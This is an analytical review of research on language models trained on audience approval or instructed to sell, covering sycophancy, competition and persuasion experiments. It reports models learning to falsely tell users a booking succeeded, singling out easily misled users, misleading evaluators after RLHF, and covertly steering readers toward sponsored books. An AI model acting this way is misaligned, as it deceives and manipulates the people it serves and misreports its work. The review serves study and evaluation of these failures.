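This result depends on the assumption that readers choose the faulty draft 60% of the time. At 50%, the share of drafts with unsupported claims would stay at 2%, and below 50% it would fall. Suppose some readers catch the false claim and always choose the clean draft, while the rest still prefer the faulty one 60% of the time. The faulty draft then loses its advantage once readers catch the claim in one contest out of six. If they catch it in one out of four, a round of training lowers the share from 2% to 1.8%, so an audience can reverse the effect without catching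 most false claims.

El and Zou don't report how often drafts with unsupported claims won, and evidence from other settings gives little reason to assume that such claims are a large advantage. In political conversations, telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had AI agents bid against each other and found that they deceived in more than 84% of cases by default. Explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5's bids more deceptive but didn't help the agents win more often.

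An evaluator can measure the advantage directly by taking clean pitches, adding one unsupported claim to a copy of each, and showing both versions to the audience. An ordinary training run produces too few pairs in which only one draft is faulty. If 2% of drafts are faulty, only about 40 of 1,024 pairs would qualify, which gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

Choosing from more drafts changes which faults spread. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses best-of-k selection and shows that the share of drafts with a given fault changes by

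k · Cov(g, U^(k−1)).

Here g is 1 if a draft has the fault and 0 if it doesn't, and U is the fraction of the model's drafts that score no higher than this one. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if faulty drafts tend to rank high. With two drafts and the figures above, the formula gives the same rise of 0.39 points. As k grows, U^(k−1) approaches zero for all but the highest-scoring drafts, so the result depends on how often those drafts have the fault.

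Suppose 2% of drafts have some fault. A fifth of these rank in the top tenth of all drafts, and the rest are spread evenly over the bottom half. Choosing the better of two drafts cuts the faulty share to 1.56%, but choosing the best of sixteen raises it to 3.26%. A company that has only tested how faulty drafts fare in pairs therefore can't assume that the fault will stay rare when a reward model picks from a larger batch.

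### Why one round doesn't explain the largest rise

Even if drafts with an unsupported claim always won, one round couldn't quite double their share. But the share of Qwen's social media posts with unsupported numbers rose by 189% after one round with text feedback, from 1.66% to 4.79%, so something besides the audience's choice of drafts must have contributed. That choice alone could have raised the share to at most 3.29%, and to only 1.99% if drafts with an unsupported claim beat those without one 60% of the time.

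Part of the gap may be chance. The untrained Qwen's rate was 2.70% in the repeat with demographic profiles, so the average of the two rates, 2.18%, is probably a better baseline. From that baseline, the rise to 4.79% is about 120% and the ceiling is 4.31%, which makes the gap much smaller. But the rate could get close to the ceiling only if posts with unsupported numbers won almost every contest, which seems unlikely when the error can be as small as a death toll of 80 instead of 78.

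Text feedback itself is a more likely cause. Selection could produce the 3.2% that Qwen averaged across the two audiences after rejection fine-tuning, but after text feedback Qwen was at 4.79% with both audiences. The ceiling on selection doesn't limit what a model learns from predicting readers' comments. If readers often praise concrete figures, the model may learn to include figures whether or not the article supplies them.

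The model may be generalising a style, such as giving specific figures, and El and Zou's example about a bombing in Quetta fits this explanation. The untrained model's post gave no casualty figures. The post written after rejection fine-tuning gave correct figures, and the one written after text feedback gave the wrong death toll. To test this explanation, an evaluator could count all the numbers in the posts, right and wrong. If the posts contain more numbers but the error rate per number is unchanged, the model has only learned to include more figures. A higher error rate per number would mean that training has also made it less accurate.

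Fine-tuning on social media text may reduce accuracy regardless of what readers prefer. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) trained models on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that their scores on a standard test of truthfulness fell about as much as when they were trained on the same amount of Reddit text. El and Zou trained their models on drafts the models had written, not on other people's posts, so the loss of accuracy may have been smaller. Training a copy of Qwen on randomly chosen drafts would show how much of the rise in false claims happens without an audience.

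### Other models trained on approval

The increases are much larger in experiments that train on approval for longer. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that helps a shopper choose among three products in a simulated shop. The shopper sees only the prices and asks for a particular feature. The researchers varied whether the assistant's information said the cheapest product had the feature, said it lacked the feature, or left this out. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

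| The assistant's information about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not given | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row is the silicone case, in which the model fills a gap with a pleasing guess. The bottom row is worse because the claim contradicts information the assistant has. Repeated selection could produce changes of this size without a strong preference for false claims. With the same 60% advantage as in the worked example, about 15 rounds would raise a share from 20.9% to 84.4%.

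Training didn't seem to distort the model's beliefs, which Liang and colleagues estimated from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between the model's claims and those beliefs, so a score near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. In the Old Bailey experiment, by contrast, the models increasingly labeled their own fabrications as accurate. Whether training on approval distorts a model's beliefs may depend on the task, and an evaluator shouldn't assume that a trained model will label its false claims as false when asked.

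Liang and colleagues also looked at which tactics led shoppers to worse choices. Before training, unsupported claims did about as much damage as paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements. After training, the damage from paltering nearly doubled (from −0.49 to −0.89 on their scale of how well the purchase served the shopper), while the damage from unsupported claims hardly changed. A check that compares each claim with the source text would miss paltering, the more harmful tactic after training, because the statements it uses are true.

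Two earlier studies found similar effects. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the trained model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip.

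In another task, a simulated therapy chat, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background details and behaved well with everyone else. A fault that affects 2% of customers can raise the overall rate by at most two percentage points, so El and Zou's election tests, with margins of about two points or more, could miss such a fault. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for the customers who seem easiest to mislead.

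Both of those experiments used artificial settings, and Williams and colleagues used no human raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested trained models on people. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a long passage was right, given the model's argument for it. Training with a reward model built from human judgments raised approval by 6.0 percentage points, but accuracy barely improved. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Similar training on programming tasks raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 29.6% to 47.9%.

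These evaluators could read the passage and earned more for correct judgments. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Access to the evidence helps little if checking a claim takes longer than people are willing to spend. Shoppers may likewise leave a claim unchecked if reading the specification sheet takes too long, even when it is one click away.

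Wen and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding it for answers that were actually correct. That model became more accurate, and when it was wrong, it misled people far less often. So the harm came mainly from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### What rivalry adds

El and Zou blame competition for the race to the bottom they predict, since each seller has a reason to train harder to avoid losing business. But they didn't train any model without competition, so their study can't separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of seeking approval. They could have trained one copy of the model on pitches that customers judged one at a time, deciding only whether to buy the product, and another copy against a rival seller's model that was also learning. If the second copy became less honest than the first, rivalry would be the likely reason.

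Training can make a model misleading even without competition. The shopping assistant, the booking assistant and the question-answering model had no rivals, yet they became much more misleading than El and Zou's sales models did. The simplest explanation is that training on approval from people who can't check the claims is enough to make models misleading, and that competition matters mostly because it gives companies a reason to train on approval.

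Simulated markets give some evidence that competition can make exaggeration worse. In *Toolflation*, the seller model that exaggerated most copied the wording of the competitors that buyers chose most often. This suggests how one seller's successful exaggeration could spread. But Tang and colleagues found severe exaggeration in only one of their five seller models, so competition doesn't lead every model to exaggerate severely.

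*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) had AI agents run competing businesses and email each other. A classifier labeled 12.6% of 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. The results only partly fit a race to the bottom. Agents were more likely to send a misaligned email after receiving one, but the rate of such emails declined as the businesses kept operating. The study covered only one competitive setting, so it can't show what would have happened without rivals.

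*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of competitive pressure. It compared a market where sellers had only a reputation to protect with one where they could also back their claims with warrants. Warrants brought deception close to zero when sellers faced higher platform fees or a debt crisis, but in a price war, deception was about as high as in the reputation-only market. Price competition may therefore weaken a safeguard that works under other financial pressures.

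### When rivals bring out the truth

A long tradition in economics and law holds that competing persuaders reveal more than a single one would. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) reviews the theory of persuasion games, in which sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence what they buy. Sellers in these games can withhold information but can't lie. A sceptical buyer assumes the worst about anything left out, so a seller with good news has every reason to announce it. For example, if sellers of waterproof cases always advertise the fact, buyers can infer that a case isn't waterproof when its seller doesn't mention it.

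In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that a buyer who is well informed and reasons this way may not need competition between sellers. For a less sophisticated buyer, competition is not generally enough, though it helps if the sellers' interests are sufficiently opposed. An ordinary shopper reading two pitches is probably closer to the less sophisticated buyer. A language model can also make claims that the shopper can't verify, which these games rule out.

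Competition can even reduce what honest sellers reveal. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example with two drug companies. Each company's drug works well for 20% of consumers, and each company can reveal which consumers those are or keep quiet. Half the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it has more than a 50% chance of working well for them. The table gives each company's share of consumers.

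| | B keeps quiet | B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps quiet** | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| **A reveals** | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

Both companies would sell more if both revealed the facts. But whatever B does, A sells more by keeping quiet, because consumers who learn that A's drug won't work for them switch to B's. B faces the same choice, so neither reveals anything. If each company can also publish facts about the other's drug, though, each gains by revealing where its rival's drug fails, and consumers can end up fully informed.

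Gentzkow and Kamenica generalize this point. Competition is certain to reveal at least as much information as collusion, whatever the sellers want, only if each seller can provide any additional information that all of them could provide together. A seller who can describe only its own product doesn't meet that condition. Their model also assumes that providing information is free, that everyone sees it, and that no seller can drown out a rival with useless messages. The last assumption looks doubtful for language models, which can produce text at almost no cost. In a companion paper, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), senders privately see the results of their own investigations and choose what to pass on. Greater competition still tended to increase the information revealed, but the messages were again verifiable.

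Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply this kind of theory to AI. A user consults several AI systems, each with its own goals, before choosing an action. The main condition is that some weighted average of the systems' goals comes close to the user's own. Formally, there must be weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and a constant c such that

| Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

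for every action *a* and state of the world *y*, where Uᵢ is the value of the outcome to system *i* and *u* is its value to the user. In their example, several medical AIs all prefer better treatment, but each also favours the drugs of a different manufacturer. Averaged together, the biases cancel and the preference for better treatment remains.

If the user could learn the best action from a perfectly aligned system, then in any equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse with the biased ones. To see why, suppose one system switched to giving her the most helpful answers possible. In equilibrium no system gains by switching, so the weighted average of their goals can't rise either. That average is within ε of the user's own goal, so the switch would help her by at most 2ε.

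The condition fails for sellers who care only about the sale. Suppose two firms sell rival watch cases, and each gains 1 if the shopper buys its case and 0 otherwise. No weighted average of the firms' payoffs depends on which case is good. If a purchase is worth 1 to the shopper when the case is good and 0 when it is bad, the smallest possible ε is 0.5. The theorem then guarantees only that the shopper loses at most 1, which is already the most the shopper could lose.

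If the sellers also depend on satisfied customers, they have some concern for quality, and competition can cancel out each firm's bias toward its own product. But it can't cancel the firms' shared interest in getting the shopper to buy something. Rival candidates fit the theory better here, since a vote for one is a vote the other doesn't get.

The theorem also assumes that the user knows how each AI behaves and draws correct conclusions from what it tells her. Collina and colleagues relax this assumption in another version, where the user evaluates all the systems first and then relies on the best one. This is more like a company choosing a supplier than a shopper reading two pitches. The averaging condition held up well when they tested it on film ratings, ethical judgments and opinion polls, but they did not test it on sales or campaigning.

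So competition between persuaders helps under fairly specific conditions, and El and Zou's contest meets none of them.

| Condition | El and Zou's contest | Online shop | Election |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audience can check claims | No, it never sees the source text | Partly, from specifications and reviews | Partly, from news reports and public records |
| Misled people can take their custom elsewhere next time | No, each choice stands alone | Yes, if the seller depends on repeat purchases | Only at the next election |
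| Rivals can rebut each other | No, neither message answers the other | Rarely on a product page | Yes, in debates and advertisements |

El and Zou's design therefore leaves out all the conditions that might make competition useful, so their results are better evidence about markets where buyers can't check claims, don't return and hear no rebuttal than about other markets. These conditions also have to affect the training signal. Training can account for repeat custom by including whether customers come back, or hindsight feedback, which they give once they know how a purchase turned out. For rebuttal to count, the audience has to hear the rival's reply before it chooses.

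## Testing sales persuasion on real shoppers

El and Zou's test with 38 people recorded only which of two pitches each person preferred. Experiments with real shoppers can also record whether people notice that a model is steering them, whether they still want the product when offered cash instead, and whether they later return it. An evaluator needs these measures because a message can increase sales and still leave the buyer worse off.

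### The e-book experiment

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book to receive after the study. The catalogue held 5,495 Kindle books with an average price of $7.40. Whenever the system returned a set of books, it treated a random fifth of them as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or cheaper on average than the rest, and a reader who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

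Each reader saw one of five versions of the shop:

- **Search:** a page of ten results, with the two sponsored books at the top.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot that found five books and showed the sponsored one first, with the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Persuasion:** the same chatbot, except that it wrote the descriptions and had instructions to push readers strongly towards the sponsored book without revealing that it was doing so.
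- **Labelled persuasion:** the same push, but with a warning beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
- **Concealed persuasion:** instructions to persuade subtly, so that readers wouldn't notice.

The researchers randomly assigned each reader a chatbot running one of five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2.

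| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
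| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot changed the share of sponsored choices by only 4.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade shoppers raised the share by another 34.4 points, with an interval from 25.4 to 43.3.

All five models steered readers. In the persuasion condition, the share of sponsored choices ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between models after correcting for the number of comparisons. But each model had only about 80 readers per condition, too few to rule out a real gap that large, so a company has to test its own model to know how strongly it steers people.

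### Whether readers noticed, and whether labels helped

After choosing, readers were asked whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then marked the books they thought the system favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of marked books that really were sponsored, and readers who noticed no bias score zero. Accuracy in the persuasion condition was only 17.9%, mainly because just 22.3% of readers reported bias. Of the books those readers marked, 80.1% were sponsored.

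Concealment lowered detection accuracy to 9.5%, but it also made the chatbot less persuasive. The instructions for that condition told the models to keep all descriptions about the same length. Sponsored books got about 67 more words than the others without that rule and 29 more with it. Concealed persuasion still beat chat placement by 13.8 points, about 40% of open persuasion's advantage. Evaluators therefore can't treat a lack of complaints from test users as a sign that a chatbot is neutral.

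Labels and a warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that such disclosure is necessary but far from sufficient. That seems right, since more than half the readers still chose a sponsored book. But the interval for the difference runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the disclosure may have made no difference or may have removed over 40% of the chatbot's effect. The comparison is also less reliable because the labelled condition was a separate study with its own participants, run in February 2026, while the unlabelled one ran in January.

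Surprisingly, only 39.9% of readers in the labelled condition reported bias, even though the shop had told them about the promotion. The question may partly explain this, since readers may not think of an openly labelled advertisement as bias. Asking people which books carried a label would have shown whether they had overlooked the labels or had seen them and bought anyway. A regulator deciding how sellers must label advertising would want to know which was more common, because the two failures need different remedies.

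### Whether readers wanted the books

After choosing a book, readers could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and no two conditions differed significantly. Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that the chatbots had truly convinced readers, because those who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the dollar.

Alternatively, most participants may not have cared much which book they got. In every condition, more than 60% preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much. It is easy to steer people between options they barely distinguish, and doing so does them little harm. A shopper choosing a laptop or a pension has stronger preferences and more to lose, and might resist more.

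Persuasion may have made the books slightly more attractive for a while. Across the three persuasion conditions combined, 38.2% of readers kept their book, compared with 31.7% across search and chat placement combined. The gap is 6.5 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Salvi and colleagues didn't plan this comparison, so it is only suggestive. They then told readers which books were sponsored and let them choose again. The gap shrank to 3.7 points, which could be due to chance.

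The experiment's closest measure of regret is how many readers changed their choice after the debriefing. In the persuasion condition, 26 of the roughly 152 readers who had kept their book switched to the dollar, or about one in six. In the search condition, 10 of about 133 did, or one in thirteen. Five readers in each group switched the other way. The share keeping the book fell by only 5 points in the persuasion group as a whole, but the reaction was fairly large among those who had wanted the book. They may have been reacting more to the deception than to the book, since the debriefing told them about both.

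The readers never received their books, so nobody can check how satisfied they were later. After collecting the data, the researchers found that they couldn't deliver e-books, so they paid each reader who had chosen to keep one its retail price instead. This doesn't affect the choices, because readers made them believing they were real, but the only evidence about fit is what readers predicted. Their confidence that the book suited them was about the same after persuasion (3.79 out of 5) as after an ordinary search (3.85).

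### How the models steered readers

Salvi and colleagues sorted the models' tactics into eleven kinds, six that promote a book and five that criticize one. Three language models labelled every description, and a tactic counted only if all three marked it as present. The table shows the main tactics in the persuasion condition and the difference in how often each appeared in descriptions of sponsored books and other books.

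| Tactic | What the model wrote | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Positive amplification | Superlatives and emotional language beyond the catalogue's description | +96 |
| Personalization | A link between the book and the reader's stated tastes | +65 |
| Embellishment | Claims of acclaim that the catalogue neither supports nor contradicts | +43 |
| Social proof | Popularity as a reason to read the book | +33 |
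| Hard fabrication | Positive claims that the catalogue contradicts | +3 |
| Understated description | A flat summary that gives no reason to be interested | −42 |
| Active hedging | Caveats and warnings | −55 |

The remaining tactics were unfavourable comparisons with another book, unverifiable criticism, false criticism, and presenting sponsorship as a mark of quality. When the sponsorship labels were on, models occasionally used the disclosure as a selling point in this last way.

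Outright false claims were rare, even though none of the instructions told the models to describe the books truthfully and the persuasion instructions mentioned that participants had consented to deception. But the count covers only some of the claims an evaluator would call unsupported. "Embellishment" applies to claims about a book's reception, and "hard fabrication" applies only when the catalogue contradicts the claim. If a model invents a twist ending for a thriller and the catalogue doesn't mention the ending, neither label applies. The invented ending is the same kind of claim as the one in the silicone watch case, so the 3-point figure is best treated as a minimum.

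The tactics most strongly associated with sponsored choices involved how the model presented the other books. Conversations in which the model hedged about every other book but never about the sponsored one were about 21 points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than those in which it treated them alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of the other books and 12 points for personalization. Fabrication had no clear association in either direction, with an interval from −42 to +10 points. These are correlations, and the model may have hedged more with readers who were already easier to sway.

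Fact-checking the sponsored book's description would miss most of this, because a dull summary of a rival book contains nothing false. The experiment's random sponsorship suggests a better test, which is to have a model describe the same product twice, once with a sponsorship flag and once without, and compare length, caveats and enthusiasm. Any consistent difference comes from the flag, because the product is the same.

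*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) offers some evidence that users can counter sponsored recommendations by asking for a table of the options. It builds on an earlier test in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently favoured it. The strongest user request against this cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. A table probably helps because it shows the same facts about every option, which leaves little room for flat summaries and selective warnings. However, the experiment tested models rather than shoppers, and a shopper who suspects nothing has no particular reason to ask for a table.

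### What the e-book result can't settle

The models in the e-book experiment followed instructions to persuade but were not trained on readers' choices. The result therefore shows how much models can sway people when given a few paragraphs of instructions, not what training on audience preferences adds. Meta did train AdLlama on people's clicks, but it did not report on the model's honesty. To test how such training affects both persuasion and honesty, an experimenter would take two copies of a chatbot, train one on which books readers chose, give both the same instructions, and compare readers' choices and the book descriptions.

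One chatbot also described all five books. No rival seller could object to a lukewarm summary, and Salvi and colleagues asked readers not to look up the books elsewhere. A seller writing its own product page doesn't control how competitors describe theirs, so it can't use the tactics associated with the largest gains. The 61.2% is therefore evidence of a risk from assistants that compare products for people, but a poor estimate of what better sales copy can do. It is also far from the 6-point advantage in El and Zou's human test.

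### When AI assistance left buyers better off

A retailer's sales records can show whether people were happy with their purchases afterwards, which the e-book experiment couldn't. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, analysed seven randomized trials run at a large cross-border online retailer between September 2023 and June 2024. They had individual sales records for five of the trials, and returns and customer ratings for four of those five. They followed returns for a year after purchase.

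| Use of AI | Compared with | Change in sales | Returns and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before buying | A message that no help was available | +16.3% | Positive ratings up 4.5% (p < 0.10) |
| Rewriting of search queries | Basic translation | +2.9% | No clear change |
| Product descriptions | Existing human-written text, if any | +2.1% | Returns down 3.9% |
| Push messages | Standard human-written messages | +1.6%, not significant | Returns down 11.4% |
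| Titles for Google ads | Human-written titles | −4.5%, not significant | No data |

The product descriptions most clearly benefited buyers. Nearly half the retailer's own products had little or no text on their pages, and the AI added structured descriptions in the customer's language. Customers bought slightly more and returned a smaller share of their purchases, which is consistent with the descriptions helping them avoid the wrong product. The trial covered 4.8 million customers, so the fall in returns is unlikely to be due to chance.

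The chatbot's 16.3% figure is harder to interpret, because the customers in the comparison group got no help and may have left in frustration. Follow-up tests partly address this by comparing the chatbot with human staff. The chatbot did about as well as the staff, and customers who could be transferred from the chatbot to a person spent 11.5% more than those who dealt only with people, although the evidence for the 11.5% figure is weaker (p < 0.10).

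The return data are also weak evidence that the chatbot didn't mislead shoppers. The chatbot made a purchase 21.7% more likely, so roughly 18% of the buyers who used it wouldn't otherwise have bought. These extra buyers are the people a misleading chatbot would have harmed, but the return rate covers all buyers, and only 3,076 people in the trial bought anything. Suppose that 5% of orders are normally returned and that the extra buyers returned 10%. The return rate among all buyers who used the chatbot would rise to only 5.9%, and with a margin of error of about 1.7 points, the trial could miss that increase.

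Newer and less active customers increased their spending most, perhaps because they needed the help more or because they were easier to persuade. Fang and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. The retailer didn't share the chatbot's conversations, so nobody outside the company can check them for false claims. One of the researchers worked for the retailer at the time and two were its consultants. An evaluator with access to the conversations could compare return rates for customers who received an unsupported claim and those who didn't, which would test much more directly whether dishonesty harms customers.

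### A sales agent trained on real conversations

Javo, the sales agent fine-tuned on millions of commercial conversations, is the only product in these trials known to have been trained on customers' behaviour. In the vendor's own test, Tannenbaum randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across about 100 websites to Javo, to an agent built on a frontier model, to human sales staff or to no agent.

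Javo increased revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (interval 5.1% to 14.9%) and by 16.9% compared with the frontier agent (11.2% to 22.6%). These figures imply that revenue per visitor was about 6% lower with the frontier agent than with no agent. Perhaps a general-purpose assistant talks some customers out of buying, which might be good for them, or perhaps the frontier agent was poorly suited to the job.

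Only 8% of visitors in the trial used either agent, and those who used Javo made purchases 21.6% more often than those who used the frontier agent. If order sizes were the same and the agents had no effect on other visitors, the visitors who chatted must have brought in about 78% of the frontier group's revenue for the overall increase to reach 16.9%. The intervals around these estimates are wide enough that the share could be as low as about 43%, so the figures are compatible. A shop considering the product should still ask for separate revenue figures for visitors who chatted and those who didn't.

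Javo's advantage over human staff in purchases was 0.5% (interval −5.0% to 6.0%), and customers rated the two almost identically (4.42 and 4.43). People can be pleased with a conversation that sold them the wrong thing, so returns, cancellations and complaints would be better evidence than ratings, especially if the vendor split them by whether the agent's claims matched the shop's catalogue.

The trial also compares complete products, not one model before and after training. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a later paper by the same vendor, acknowledges that the trial doesn't identify why Javo sold more. It adds a small pilot in which GPT-5-nano gave advice on five invented products, once as a general assistant and once as a sales representative. It proposed a concrete next step in all five cases as a sales representative, but in only two as an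 assistant. It made a clear and correct product choice in three cases in each role. Some replies contained offers that the product information didn't support. Five cases can't establish a rate, but they illustrate how a chatbot can become pushier without giving better advice.

### Advertising inside chatbots

Steering like that in the e-book experiment would matter most in assistants that people already consult before they buy. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) cites a 2025 measurement that about 2% of ChatGPT conversations were about product and service recommendations. OpenAI now says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, so even a small share of conversations is a large number. The company has also built an advertising business around ChatGPT within a year.

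Before testing advertisements in ChatGPT, OpenAI set out its rules in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Advertisements would be clearly labelled and separate from the answers, and would not influence them. Advertisers would not see conversations, but the advertisements would match the topic of the current one and appear below the answer. The test would exclude users OpenAI believed to be under 18, as well as topics such as health and politics.

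OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free tier and the cheap Go subscription. People on the free tier can turn the advertisements off if they accept fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts the number of countries with advertisements at 89. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, and 20,000 advertisers as recently as late August.

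*Just Ask for a Table* reports that Google acted earlier, extending ads in AI Overviews (the generated summaries in its search results) to desktop in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December.

A labelled advertisement below an answer most resembles the chat placement condition in the e-book experiment, where promotion had little effect. It is milder in some ways, since it sits outside the recommendations. If OpenAI keeps to its rules, the 61.2% result doesn't apply to ordinary ChatGPT advertisements.

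In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced a test of Sponsored Agents, a newer format that comes closer to labelled persuasion. People who click an advertisement can chat with an agent that the business sponsors. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that these chats are clearly labelled as advertising and kept separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier conversations. People can ask the agent about specifications and compare products before going to the company's website.

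Someone who has clicked on an advertisement knows more about whose interests the agent serves than someone using an apparently neutral shopping assistant. But readers in the e-book experiment also had a warning and labels, and 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. Whether a Sponsored Agent persuades fairly will depend on its instructions, what it may write about competing products, and what the business rewards it for.

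OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced wider measurement tools and partnerships in October. Businesses need such tools to find out whether their advertisements work. The same records of who clicked and who bought could also be used for audience-preference training, although OpenAI hasn't announced such a use for Sponsored Agents.

Outsiders can test the promise that advertisements don't affect answers, and the free tier's opt-out allows a fairly clean comparison. An evaluator could ask the same shopping questions from free accounts with advertisements on and off, then compare how often the advertised brands appear and how favorably ChatGPT describes them. The evaluator should use the consumer website, because answers there can differ from those from OpenAI's programming interface, and should repeat each question many times, because ChatGPT may recommend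 different products each time. If a brand normally appears in 20% of answers, the evaluator would need about 1,100 answers from each group of accounts to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%.

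## Testing political persuasion on real people

El and Zou's vote gains came entirely from simulated voters. Several larger experiments have measured how much real people change their views when a language model argues with them about politics, and one also used earlier participants' changes of mind to make its models more persuasive. Such methods can work, but models often become less accurate as they become more persuasive. The experiments are weaker evidence about elections, because the researchers paid people to take part and didn't observe how anyone voted.

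### An experiment with 76,977 people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in points on that scale.

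Participants earned their fee after two exchanges and could stop there. On average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes.

In the British study, conversation persuaded people more than a single text did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller American study, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British result is more precise because the study was larger, and it means evaluators can't use figures from chats to judge a one-paragraph campaign statement.

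To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out all 466,769 checkable claims in the models' messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also rated 198 messages, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.84. But all 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence that the ratings are reliable for other models' messages. The researchers also chose messages from across the range of accuracy, which tends to raise a correlation.

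### Best-of-k selection and imitation

The second experiment tested two ways of using earlier participants' reactions to make a model more persuasive. For one of these, best-of-k selection, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict from a partial conversation how persuaded the person would be at the end. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment.

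In new conversations, the language model wrote *k* candidate replies to each message, and the system sent the one that the reward model scored highest given the conversation so far. Hackenburg and colleagues set *k* to 12 in the second experiment and 20 in the third. With 12 candidates, the language model writes 84 replies in a seven-turn conversation, and the person sees seven. The language model's parameters never change, so an evaluator has to test the whole system with the selection switched on.

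In the second method, the researchers fine-tuned the models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive dialogues from the first experiment. This resembles El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning, except that the audience was human and the researchers selected dialogues by comparing conversations with different people.

Both methods went into two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and with 405 billion.

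| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12 selection | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitation of persuasive dialogues | +0.26 points (p = 0.23) | +4.89 points |

Without either method, the models moved people by 7.3 points, so selection made them about a third more persuasive. The smaller Llama's effect rose from roughly 6 points to 9, matching or exceeding that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At least as of 2024, a campaign could therefore match a frontier model's persuasive effect with a smaller model.

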